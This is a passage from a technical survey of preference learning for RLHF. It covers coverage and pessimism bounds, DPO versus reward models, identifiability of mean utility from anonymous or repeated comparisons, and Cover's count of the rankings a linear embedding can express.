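where π* is the best policy. The last factor is the coverage term. Suppose a fraction p of the comparisons have feature difference u(π*) and the rest are at right angles to it. The coverage term is then 1/√p, so the bound depends on the pn comparisons that bear on the best policy.

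The data need to cover only the best policy because, as long as θ* is in the plausible set, no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true advantage. The algorithm can therefore choose a worse policy only if the best policy's pessimistic value is below its true advantage, and the coverage term limits that gap. The same argument applies to any other policy in place of π*, so the algorithm does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well.

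The linear form helps here because coverage depends on features, so the dataset need not contain the best answer. For example, answer 4 appears in no comparison, but its features differ from those of answer 3 by (0, 1, 0), the same as the difference between answers 1 and 2. Comparing answers 1 and 2 therefore also shows how good answer 4 is relative to answer 3.

Pessimism needs a reference point v that the data connect to the best answer. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data. In their example this is answer 2, which appears in every comparison. Answer 1 then has a well-measured advantage over v, while answers 3 and 4 get a large penalty, so for large n the pessimistic policy always gives answer 1 and loses 1.0. The theorem still holds, because with this v the coverage term grows like √n and the bound never becomes small.

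Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a constant times Λ√(d/n) across all problems with a coverage term of at most Λ. The pessimistic algorithm's dependence on d, n and coverage therefore cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. This lower bound contains no factor of 1/γ, so it does not show that the exponential dependence on the size of reward gaps is unavoidable.

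With a neural network, computing the worst plausible reward is usually impractical. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF has a similar effect because it keeps the policy close to the starting model. The effect is only partly similar, since the KL penalty discourages all movement away from the starting model, while pessimism discourages movement in directions where the evidence is weak. In the four-answer example, suppose the starting model gives each answer a quarter of the time, for an average true reward of −0.45. If answer 2 has beaten answer 3 and β = 1, training on the fitted reward with a KL penalty lowers the average to about −0.74, which is better than the greedy policy's −0.9 but worse than the starting model.

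### Rankings of more than two answers

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of more than two answers, like those InstructGPT's contractors made. Each answer y takes first place with probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)), second place is filled from the remaining answers by the same rule, and so on. A developer can maximize the likelihood of the full ranking or, as the InstructGPT team did, split a ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons.

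Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimates from the full likelihood and from split rankings both converge to θ*. The full-likelihood estimate has a smaller variance when n is large, and in their simulations its advantage was greater for rankings of nine than for rankings of four.

### Predicting choices and recovering weights

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, reached conclusions that look much less favourable. They also assume a linear utility, with non-negative weights that sum to one, but they distinguish the goal of predicting which answer in a new pair has the higher true utility from the goal of recovering the weights. They ask for methods that work whatever pairs the data contain.

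Without noise, each choice shows which side of a plane the d-dimensional weight vector lies on. Classical results imply that about (d + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons are then enough to predict all but a fraction ε of new pairs correctly, with probability at least 1 − δ.

With Bradley–Terry noise, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially in 1/ε. The proof uses a dataset that repeats one pair of answers whose features are almost identical. If the reward gap is 0.01, for example, people choose the better answer 50.25% of the time. It then takes about 160,000 comparisons for the expected majority to be two standard errors from a tie, and more if the gap is smaller.

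Zhu and colleagues' bound still holds in this case, because they measure the error in the size of the gap. An estimate of −0.01 for a gap of 0.01 is off by 0.02, and choosing the worse answer lowers the reward by only 0.01. Ge and colleagues count the same mistake as a complete failure to predict the pair. For RLHF, the size of the error is usually the better measure, since confusing answers that are almost equally good reduces a policy's reward very little. Ge and colleagues also prove that prediction needs only polynomially many comparisons if the pairs are spread out enough that near-ties are rare.

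Recovering the weights can be impossible even without noise. Suppose one answer in every pair is better on every feature. Since the weights are non-negative, people always choose that answer whatever their weights are, so we can't learn from the data how they trade one feature against another.

Noise helps in this case. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people choose the worse answer depends on the size of the reward gap, so the gap can be estimated from that frequency. Gaps for enough different pairs determine the weights, which is how Zhu and colleagues' estimate can converge on the same pairs. Their bound yields one on the ordinary distance between θ̂ and θ* only if the smallest eigenvalue of M stays above some positive number, which means that the data must cover every direction. Ge and colleagues extend this positive result to other noise models. The result depends heavily on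 knowing the noise model, since using the wrong one would give the wrong gaps.

### Choosing which comparisons to collect

A developer who can choose the questions can achieve Ge and colleagues' second goal without relying on lucky data. Their algorithm for noise-free answers works like a binary search. It presents a pair whose feature difference splits the remaining weight vectors roughly in half, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats this along each dimension. About d·log(√d/ε) questions bring the estimate within ε of the true weights.

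When answers are noisy, the algorithm asks each question many times and takes the majority answer. With ten features, an ε of 0.1 and Bradley–Terry noise, the analysis requires a few hundred thousand repetitions of each question. Taking the majority discards the information about gap sizes that the answer frequencies contain. The developer must also be able to construct two options with a prescribed feature difference. This is easy if the features are, for example, the price and size of a flat, but nobody knows how to write two texts whose hidden states differ by exactly a given vector.

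A more practical approach is to choose comparisons from existing prompts and answers. Das and colleagues' method, which selects the pair with the most uncertain reward gap, has a shortfall of order d√(κ/n), where κ corresponds to 1/γ. This bound has no coverage term. The sum of the squared uncertainties of the chosen pairs grows only like d·log n, so their average uncertainty must fall as n increases. Since the algorithm always picks the most uncertain pair, every other pair is at least as certain. In the four-answer example, the algorithm would soon return to the comparison between answers 2 and 3.

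Li and colleagues get the same rate with much less computation. Maximum likelihood estimation goes back over all the data each time a new comparison arrives, while their method uses each comparison once and then discards it. Each update step is the gradient of the new comparison's loss multiplied by the inverse of the accumulated curvature matrix. That matrix uses the estimated reward gap of each comparison instead of the worst possible one. For a fixed dataset, this improves Zhu and colleagues' bound by a factor of √κ, so the required number of comparisons grows with κ rather than κ². At the measured κ of 172, this reduces the required number by a factor of 172.

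In their experiment, Li and colleagues fitted a reward model to 6,400 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated the answers.

| Choice of comparisons | Estimation | Accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Maximum likelihood | 69.5% | 4,876 |
| Most uncertain | Maximum likelihood | 69.8% | 4,982 |
| Random | One pass | 69.0% | 1,456 |
| Most uncertain | One pass | 70.4% | 1,489 |

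The speedup is large, but actively choosing comparisons improves accuracy only slightly. Li and colleagues stress that their method matches the accuracy of passive learning with 21% of the data. But randomly selecting the same number of comparisons comes within a percentage point of that accuracy, so most of the remaining data seem to have added little. Active selection should help more when important comparisons are rare, as in the four-answer example.

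### What the KL penalty changes

The theorems on greedy and pessimistic policies ignore the KL penalty, although almost all RLHF uses one. For a single prompt, the penalized objective is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))], summed over answers y.

As noted earlier, the best policy reweights the starting model's answers by exp(r(y)/β). To prove this, define

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

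β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero if π = π_r and positive otherwise, so π_r is the unique optimum. It is an exponentially tilted version of the starting model, and with a linear reward the tilt is exp(θ·φ(x, y)/β).

The formula also implies that training on a wrong reward r̂ instead of r loses β KL(π_r̂ ‖ π_r). For a small error e = r̂ − r, this loss is about Var(e)/(2β), where the variance is over the answers that π_r generates. Since the loss is proportional to the square of the error, and the error typically falls like 1/√n, the loss falls like 1/n, faster than the 1/√n in Zhu and colleagues' bounds.

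Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, turn this into a guarantee for a policy that uses the fitted reward directly, without pessimism. They scale rewards to between 0 and 1, so each answer's probability under the tilted policy is between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its probability under the starting model. Data that cover the starting model's answers therefore also cover those of every policy training could produce, up to a constant factor. About 1/ε comparisons are enough to come within ε of the best penalized policy, and in the online setting the total loss over T rounds grows only like log T.

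For a fixed dataset, the required number of comparisons includes the constant factor (6/β)·exp(2/β + 1), which is about 120 when β = 1 and about 80 billion when β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues' simulations used β = 1, six possible answers and a handful of features. In these simulations, greedy sampling did slightly worse than methods that add a bonus for uncertain answers, and the losses of both grew at a similar rate.

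These results are consistent with the greedy policy's failure in the four-answer example. Wu and colleagues compare their policy with the best penalized one, which must stay near the starting model, while Zhu and colleagues compare theirs with the best answer. The four-answer dataset also violates Wu and colleagues' coverage condition, which requires the data to include every answer the starting model can generate, because answer 4 never appears in it. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* proves a bound of order 1/√n for the trained policy under a linear reward, also assuming that the data cover the features well enough.

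### Training without a reward model

The tilted policy also makes it possible to skip the reward model. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which starts from the same rearranged formula:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives a likelihood that contains only the policy and the starting model. DPO adjusts the policy to maximize that likelihood, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

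Suppose the reward model can represent every linear reward θ·φ(x, y), and the policy can represent exactly the tilted policies that these rewards produce. RLHF and DPO then maximize the same likelihood over the same θ and, if both find the optimum, end up with the same policy. DPO also has the same coverage problem. In the four-answer example, it would produce the same policy as KL-penalized RLHF and therefore the same average reward, −0.74.

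The two methods can differ when one model is more flexible than the other. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, which the starting model gives equally often, and β = 1. On a quarter of prompts A is better by 6, and on the rest B is better by 1. With unlimited comparisons, the methods give A the following share of the time:

| Which models can tell the two kinds of prompt apart | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
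| Both | 99.8% on the first kind, 27% on the second | The same |
| Only the reward model | 68% on all prompts | 45% on all prompts |
| Only the policy | 45% on all prompts | 99.8% on the first kind, 27% on the second |

In the second row, the policy has to treat all prompts alike. The reward model still measures both gaps correctly, and their average favours A by 0.75, so RLHF finds the best policy available. DPO matches the overall rate at which people choose A, which is 45%. That rate hardly reflects how much better A is on the first kind of prompt, because a choice probability can't exceed 100%. In the third row, the reward model doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of prompt, so RLHF trains the policy on incorrect rewards, while DPO avoids this error.

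It is hard to say in general which row is closest to practice. A reward model only has to score an existing answer, while a policy has to produce one, which favours RLHF if scoring is easier. But a reward that is linear in a few thousand frozen features may well be less flexible than a policy with billions of trainable weights, which favours DPO.

RLHF can also apply its reward model to new prompts and answers without collecting more comparisons. In an experiment with a stream of new data, Li and colleagues found that DPO obtained less total reward than their method, which keeps updating a reward model and chooses informative pairs of promising answers. The policy had one billion parameters and another reward model scored the answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the methods compare when people judge the answers.

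## What comparisons can and cannot identify

More comparisons reduce the error in a fitted reward, but even unlimited comparisons would leave some facts about people's preferences unknown. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it.

### One person

Suppose answers A and B have features φ(A) = (1, 1) and φ(B) = (1, 0). Their feature difference is (0, 1), so θ₁ cancels and the reward gap is θ₂. Setting θ to (5, 2), (0, 2) or (−100, 2) gives the same 88% probability that the person chooses A, so repeating this comparison can never distinguish between them.

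Whether this matters depends on the other answers. If the first feature is the same for every answer to a prompt, θ₁ only adds a constant to that prompt's rewards, which changes neither the comparisons nor the policy. But if an answer C has features (0, 1), the sign of θ₁ determines whether C is better or worse than A, and comparisons of A with B provide no evidence about that sign. In general, adding to θ a vector orthogonal to every feature difference in the data never changes the likelihood. It leaves the policy unchanged only if the vector is also orthogonal to the feature differences between the answers the policy could give.

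The length of θ is ambiguous too, because it reflects both how much a person cares and how consistently they choose. A more general version of the Bradley–Terry model gives these separate parameters. The probability of a choice is σ(θ·z/s), where z is the feature difference and s measures the noise, so doubling both θ and s leaves the probability unchanged. The standard formula sets s = 1, which expresses each person's utility in units of their own noise. An alternative is to fix the length of θ at one and estimate s.

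Conventions like these, called normalisations, pick one vector from a set that fit equally well, and add no information. As Liu and colleagues note, a developer can instead use the reward model only for the comparisons and rankings it implies. The choice of scale is harmless with one person, because the trained policy depends only on θ/β and the developer can adjust β, but with several people it requires an assumption about how strongly they feel relative to one another.

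### Many people behind anonymous labels

Most preference datasets don't record who made each choice. Suppose a third of people prefer A to B by 4, and two thirds prefer B to A by 1.5. If these utilities are on a common scale, the mean gap is (4 − 1.5 − 1.5)/3 ≈ 0.33 in favour of A. People who prefer A choose it 98.2% of the time, and people who prefer B choose A 18.2% of the time, so people choose A about 44.9% of the time overall. A reward model fitted to these choices puts B ahead by log(0.551/0.449) ≈ 0.20.

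Training enlarges the mistake. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, a policy trained on the fitted reward gives A 11% of the time, whereas one trained on mean utility would give it 97% of the time.

This happens because choice probabilities cannot exceed 100%, which also explained DPO's error in the earlier example. If the people who prefer A preferred it by 40 instead of 4, the mean gap would rise to 12.3, but people would still choose A only 45.5% of the time.

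Other populations produce the same pooled choices:

| Population | Mean utility gap, A − B | Share choosing A | Chance that one person, asked twice, gives different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third prefer A by 4, two thirds prefer B by 1.5 | 0.33 | 44.9% | 21% |
| Everyone prefers B by 0.20 | −0.20 | 44.9% | 49% |
| Half prefer A by 1.56, half prefer B by 2.56 | −0.50 | 44.9% | 21% |

If each person answers once and anonymously, a developer sees only the 44.9%, so no method can determine which answer has the higher mean utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves this for any continuous model of choice with at least two answers and two types of people.

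When there are more than two answers, the fitted ranking also depends on which answers the developer compares. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, half the population has utilities of 6, 1 and 4 for three answers and the other half has 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest mean utility, 5, against 4.5 for the first. The standard fit ranks answers by how often each beats a random answer from the dataset. Raising the third answer's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% moves the first answer above the second, even with unlimited comparisons.

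Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that if feature differences follow a Gaussian distribution, the standard fit produces a θ proportional to a weighted average of people's vectors. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing the first answer. People with firm preferences have p close to 0 or 1 on most pairs, so they get less weight.

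The standard fit gives people with extremely strong preferences less weight than a plain average would, but Aouad and colleagues overstate the effect when they conclude that it ignores them. Even these people meet some pairs whose features barely differ. If there is one feature and its differences have a standard deviation of one, a person with θ = 4 has about 1.4 times the influence of a person with θ = 1.5, compared with 2.7 times in a plain average. As θ grows further, that person's influence levels off rather than falling to zero.

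### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator as a repair. It picks the θ whose predicted winner most often matches the person's choice, regardless of the size of the predicted gap. It is therefore fitted to match which answer the majority chooses, rather than how often people choose each answer, as in the standard fit.

The majority always chooses the answer with the higher mean utility if people's deviations from the mean are symmetric, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. When two answers have the same mean utility, symmetry implies that people choose each half the time. Raising one answer's mean utility then raises the share of people who choose it above half.

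For example, suppose half of people have θ = (6, 1) and half have θ = (−4, 1), so the mean is (1, 1). When two answers differ by one unit of the first feature, people choose the higher one 50.8% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of only 0.03. When they differ by one unit of the second feature, people choose the higher one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 1. A standard fit to these pairs therefore gives almost no weight to the feature people disagree about. If one answer is 0.5 higher than another on the first feature and 0.1 lower on the second, the fit would rank it lower, although its mean utility is 0.4 higher. Yet 53% of people would choose that answer, so a sign estimator given enough such trade-offs would rank it higher.

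The estimator recovers the direction of the mean θ but not its length. For this direction to be unique, the feature differences must vary continuously and include small ones in every direction. The error in the angle falls like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons, compared with four times for a standard fit to a correct model. The loss is hard to minimize exactly, and Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they gradually sharpen during training.

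The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. For each one, GPT-4o-mini was given a real person's survey answers and estimated how likely that person would be to prefer each of two chatbot answers. The researchers then fitted a linear utility to each simulated person and treated these utilities as the truth. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the fitted and true mean vectors from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked differently from the true mean from about 12% to 8%. It also did better than an algorithm that used people's identities to sort them into two, three or five groups.

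The population in this test wasn't exactly symmetric, which suggests that mild asymmetry doesn't necessarily ruin the method. But the test assumed linear utilities, and an error of 41° is still large. The method also can't help with the 44.9% example, where a third of people deviate from the mean by 3.67 and two thirds by −1.83, so symmetry fails and the majority chooses the answer with the lower mean utility.

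### One or two comparisons per person

Ge and colleagues treat the population as a probability distribution over θ and reach more optimistic conclusions. They assume that everyone's utility is linear in the same features, that every θ has length one, and that the developer can find a pair of answers whose feature difference points in any chosen direction. The basic version of their model also assumes that people answer without noise.

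Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to identify the mean θ. The developer asks each new person to compare two answers that differ in a random direction q, and records q if the person prefers the answer further in that direction and zero otherwise. For a given θ, the directions the person prefers fill the half of the sphere centred on θ. By symmetry, the average recorded value, including zeros, is c·θ, where c is about 1/√(2πd) and is the same for everyone. Averaging over people therefore gives c times the mean θ.

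Estimating the mean to within ε takes on the order of d/ε² people, where d is the number of features. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, that is about 410,000 people, multiplied by an unstated constant. Ge and colleagues show that the result also holds with Bradley–Terry noise, but the signal is weaker. If θ and the feature differences all have length one, a typical reward gap at d = 4,096 is about 1/64, so people's choices are close to coin tosses and the number of people needed grows like d² instead of d.

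One comparison per person doesn't identify how much people disagree. Suppose half of one population has θ = (1, 0) and half has (−1, 0), where the features are accuracy and brevity. In a second population, half have (0, 1) and half have (0, −1). Both populations have a mean θ of zero, and every comparison that isn't a tie splits them evenly. But when two answers differ only in accuracy, half of the first population prefers the more accurate one and half prefers the other, while everyone in the second population is indifferent.

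Asking each person two questions separates the populations. If the feature differences are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), each person in the population divided over accuracy answers yes to both questions or no to both, while each person in the population divided over brevity answers yes to one and no to the other. Ge and colleagues prove that joint answers to two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of θ. With one comparison per person, a developer can learn only how the density of people at θ differs from the density at −θ.

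Estimating fine details of the distribution this way may take an enormous number of people. For averages of products of four weights, the paper's bound on the number of people grows like d¹⁴ with two questions per person and like d² with four. Estimating the spread requires only averages of products of two weights, for which the bound grows roughly like d.

A single graded comparison per person also identifies the distribution. The developer asks whether the person prefers one answer by at least some threshold between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5 and a feature difference of (1, 0), half the people in the population divided over accuracy say yes, and nobody in the other population does. This works for almost every threshold, but the developer must control the length of the feature difference as well as its direction. Ge and colleagues give no bound on how many people the method needs.

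### Why the impossibility results differ

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous choices can't reveal which answer has the highest mean utility, while Ge and colleagues prove that one choice per person is enough. The results differ mainly because Ge and colleagues assume that θ has unit length. When people answer without noise, someone who prefers A by 4 makes the same choice as someone who prefers A by 0.04. Fixing the length of θ supplies the information about preference strength that the choices lack.

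A false assumption can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose there is only one feature and A scores one unit higher on it than B. A developer who assumes Bradley–Terry noise and a length of one for every θ would conclude from the 44.9% that 39% of people prefer A by 1 and 61% prefer B by 1. The estimated mean gap is −0.22, while the true mean gap in the first population of the table is 0.33.

Linearity matters too. Shirali and colleagues allow the utilities for one pair to be unrelated to those for any other, but if utilities are linear and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a developer could shrink the feature difference between A and B tenfold. The gaps in the first population would shrink to 0.4 and −0.15, and people would choose the answer that resembles A 50.8% of the time. Most choices would then favor the answer with the higher mean utility, because σ is almost a straight line near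 zero. But it takes about 16,000 comparisons to put 50.8% two standard errors above 50%, and a slight tendency to pick whichever answer appears on the left could easily hide the effect.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) want to recover the preferences of hidden groups, not only the mean. They argue that binary comparisons are generally not enough for this, and they recommend ternary feedback, such as rankings of three answers. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), binary comparisons are not enough because their labels mix the groups' preferences in a way that only additional structure can undo. Ge and colleagues' example of the two divided populations supports the same conclusion for one comparison per person. Their positive result for two comparisons doesn't contradict it, since that result assumes additional structure, namely unit-length vectors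 and questions in every direction.

Knowing more about the annotators can replace these assumptions. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which one person of each type judges every pair, and keep only the unanimous verdicts. In the 44.9% example, one panelist prefers A by 4 and two prefer B by 1.5. All three choose A in 3.3% of cases and B in 1.2%. The ratio of these probabilities is exp(4 − 1.5 − 1.5) = exp(1), so its logarithm is the total utility gap, and 73% of the unanimous verdicts favor A.

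However, the developer has to discard the 95.5% of cases in which the panel disagrees. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss that trains the policy directly, as DPO does, can use those cases and still converge to the right policy. In a test with simulated preferences over answer length, using the unanimous verdicts raised a reward model's agreement with the true mean utility from 89.6% to 93.9%.

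### Limited attention and defaults

Even one person's choices may not show how much better an answer is. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing one answer over another as

b + a·Δ,

where Δ is the reward gap the person would see after careful thought. The attention level a ≥ 0 measures how much of that gap affects the choice, and the default b covers influences such as the order of the answers. Both can differ from pair to pair. If people split evenly, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that hardly anyone notices.

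Choice frequencies identify only the total b + a·Δ. With suitable defaults, any rewards fit the data perfectly. Without defaults, rewards still fit perfectly as long as they rank each pair in the same order as the majority. A larger reward model can't remove this ambiguity, because it would fit the same frequencies.

Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time, but choose B over C 88% of the time because C's flaws are obvious next to B. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, yet a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A because B beats C by a wider margin than A does. The sign estimator would get this case right, because the order A, B, C agrees with all three majorities. It would still fail if a default were strong enough to reverse a majority.

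Real votes show some evidence of such inconsistencies. Xing analysed 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The votes deviate from what any single set of scores would predict by more than sampling noise would likely produce (p = 0.008). But the deviation is small, and mixing different voters and prompts could also cause it.

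Response times provide some of the information missing from choices. Xing used data from 25 people who judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, so the true gap between the bars' distances from the target was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Judging chatbot answers is harder, and a quick choice there might also result from carelessness.

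Showing each pair in both orders cancels an annotator's default preference for the left-hand answer, but not a default preference for confident or well-formatted answers, because those features stay with the answer when the order changes. To detect the second kind of default, a developer could give some annotators more time or better tools to check the facts, then see whether their choices differ from those of the other annotators.

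### Momentary noise and lasting disagreement

A single choice from each person can't separate noise from real disagreement, as the InstructGPT example showed. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that asking the same person twice can separate them. Let D be the chance that two different people disagree about a pair, and S the chance that one person, asked twice, gives different answers. If everyone shares the same preferences, D = S. In general, D − S equals twice the variance across people in the probability of choosing a given option.

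In the table of populations, D is 49% in every row. In the population where everyone prefers B by 0.20, S is also 49%, so all the disagreement is noise. In the other two populations, S is 21%, which shows a lasting split in preferences. But these two populations have opposite mean utilities despite having the same S, so asking each person twice about one pair doesn't identify the mean. Shirali and colleagues use two labels from the same person to correct DPO for the variance in preferences, and describe the correction as approximate.

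This method assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given that person's preferences. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which makes noise look like a lasting preference. Repeating the question on a later day should reduce this problem.

Some people may have no preference between two answers, or think the answers can't be compared. If they have to choose, their choices look like noise. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people abstain identifies how common this is, while repeated labels alone do not. This matters to developers because averaging more labels helps with noise and personalization helps with lasting disagreement, but neither helps when people have no preference.

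They tested the theory only on simulated data, and its guarantees require many labels because they treat each pair separately. To classify one pair with 95% confidence when the quantities lie 0.1 from the cut-offs, their bound requires about 61,000 single labels and 15,000 repeated ones. A linear reward could reduce the number of labels needed by sharing information between pairs.

### The variance of a reward

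Some reward models predict a distribution of utility for each answer, with a mean r and a standard deviation s. If the utilities are Gaussian and independent, the probability of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves this probability unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Comparisons therefore can't identify the absolute size of the variance.

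Their solution is to ask two further questions about each answer on its own, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose we set the threshold for "acceptable" at 0 and for "good" at 1. If 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 69% call another answer acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is 2. Direct comparisons of the two answers would split evenly and would not reveal this difference.

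The thresholds set the zero and unit that comparisons leave undetermined, but this works only if everyone means the same thing by "acceptable" and "good". Fang and colleagues report better reward models and policies on four datasets with split votes, but their threshold labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, not from people. The estimated variance also combines lasting disagreement with momentary noise, so developers still have to ask the same people again to separate the two.

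## Which rankings a fixed embedding can express

With a fixed feature map φ, each answer to a prompt is a fixed point in d-dimensional space, and a linear reward can rank those points only in certain orders. There may therefore be no θ that reproduces everyone's preferences, even if a developer knows them exactly.

### Answers that never come first

The reward θ·φ(x, y) measures how far an answer's embedding φ(x, y) lies in the direction of the preference vector θ. The model therefore ranks answers by their projections onto a line in that direction. Changing the direction of θ can change the ranking, but some answers never rank first for any θ.

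Suppose three answers have features (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a fourth answer, M, has features (0.6, 0.6). M lies inside the triangle that the other three form, and its features are a weighted average of theirs:

(0.6, 0.6) = 0.4·(0, 0) + 0.3·(2, 0) + 0.3·(0, 2).

M's embedding is a weighted average of the other three answers' embeddings, and because the reward is linear, M's reward is the same weighted average of their rewards. An average lies between the smallest and largest numbers that go into it, so unless all four answers tie, at least one scores higher than M and at least one scores lower. More generally, an answer whose embedding lies strictly inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex shape that contains them) is never anyone's sole first choice.

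People might well prefer M. If the features are formality and detail, for example, M suits someone who wants a moderate amount of both. But if the starting model gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time, KL-penalized training on a linear reward can raise M's share to at most 25.2%, whatever θ and β are. The same training could raise any of the other three to almost 100%.

The output layer of a language model has the same geometry, with the hidden state in place of θ and a fixed vector for each token (a word or part of a word). If a token's vector lies inside the hull of the others, the model can never make it the most likely next token. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for such tokens in 7 language models and 143 translation models. For each token, they ran a quick search for a hidden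 state that ranks it first, then used linear programming if the search failed. They found such tokens in only 13 models, all translation models, and the tokens were rare and mostly noise. A point seldom lies inside the hull of the others when the space has hundreds of dimensions.

Many language models rescale each hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer. This puts all answers on a curved surface, where no point lies inside the convex hull of the others. For each answer, there is then some θ that ranks it first, though the margin may be tiny.

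### Counting the possible rankings

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, asked how many ways an art judge could rank n paintings by a weighted sum of d numerical attributes. For each pair of paintings, the weight vectors θ that score the two equally form a hyperplane through the origin (a line when d = 2). Judges whose weights lie on opposite sides of this hyperplane rank the two paintings in opposite orders. The hyperplanes for all pairs divide the space of θ into regions, each corresponding to one ranking.

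Let Q(n, d) be the number of regions. Adding another option creates n new hyperplanes, one for each pair that it forms with an old option. A hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, so the old hyperplanes cut each new one into Q(n, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits an old region in two. The new hyperplanes don't cross inside an old region, because a judge who is indifferent between the new option and two old ones is also indifferent between those two, and so sits on an old boundary. This gives

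Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n·Q(n, d − 1), with Q(n, 1) = Q(2, d) = 2.

With two features, Q(3, 2) = 2 + 2·2 = 6, so all rankings of three options are possible. But Q(4, 2) = 6 + 3·2 = 12, so only half of the 24 rankings of four options are possible. In the triangle example, the 12 impossible rankings are the six that put M first and the six that put M last. If the four answers instead form a convex quadrilateral, each can come first for some θ. This changes which rankings are possible, but there are still 12, because the number depends only on n and d.

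The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which Cover defines as no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. It also requires that no two feature differences are parallel, which this definition does not guarantee. The corners of a square meet the definition, but they allow only eight rankings because opposite sides are parallel. Parallel differences are common with yes-or-no rubric criteria, which put every answer at a corner of a cube.

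For ten options, the recursion gives the following numbers:

| Features | Possible rankings | Share of all 3,628,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

For fixed d, the number of rankings the embedding can express grows like n^(2d−2). This is because there are about n²/2 hyperplanes, and the number of regions they form grows like the number of ways to choose d − 1 of them. Each extra feature therefore multiplies the number of expressible rankings by a factor of order n². The total number of rankings, n!, grows faster than any fixed power of n, so the share the embedding can express tends to zero as n grows.

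Cover's result also shows how suddenly the share of possible rankings falls as options are added. For n options and d features, this share equals the chance of getting at most d − 1 tails in n − 2 coin tosses, where the coins' probabilities of heads are 1/3, 1/4, …, 1/n. Most of these coins nearly always land tails, so the share is large only if d is almost as large as n. With 4,096 features, every ranking of 4,097 options is possible, but only about half of the rankings of 4,105 options are, and fewer than one in 100,000 of the rankings of 4,120.

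Nine answers to a single prompt, ranked by an annotator, are far below this limit. But the same θ has to score the answers to every prompt, and the policy can choose among far more than 4,097 answers.

### Low dimension in recommender systems

Recommender systems give each user and each item a vector, and use the inner product to predict how much the user will like the item. They learn the item vectors from users' choices, whereas a developer with a frozen φ cannot change the option embeddings. If the vectors have only one dimension, a recommender can produce only two rankings, typically the most popular items first or the same list reversed.

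In *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) trained a widely used recommendation model with 64 to 4,096 dimensions on data about 20,108 films and 41,140 songs, and with 8 to 512 dimensions on 3,423 items from the review site Epinions. The smallest models recommended the most popular items far more than the larger ones did. Accuracy levelled off at about 1,024 dimensions for films, but kept improving with more dimensions for songs and Epinions items.

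Larger models also recommended a wider range of items. Some pairs of models were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how much of the catalogue they ever recommended, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss that a model recommends too narrow a range.

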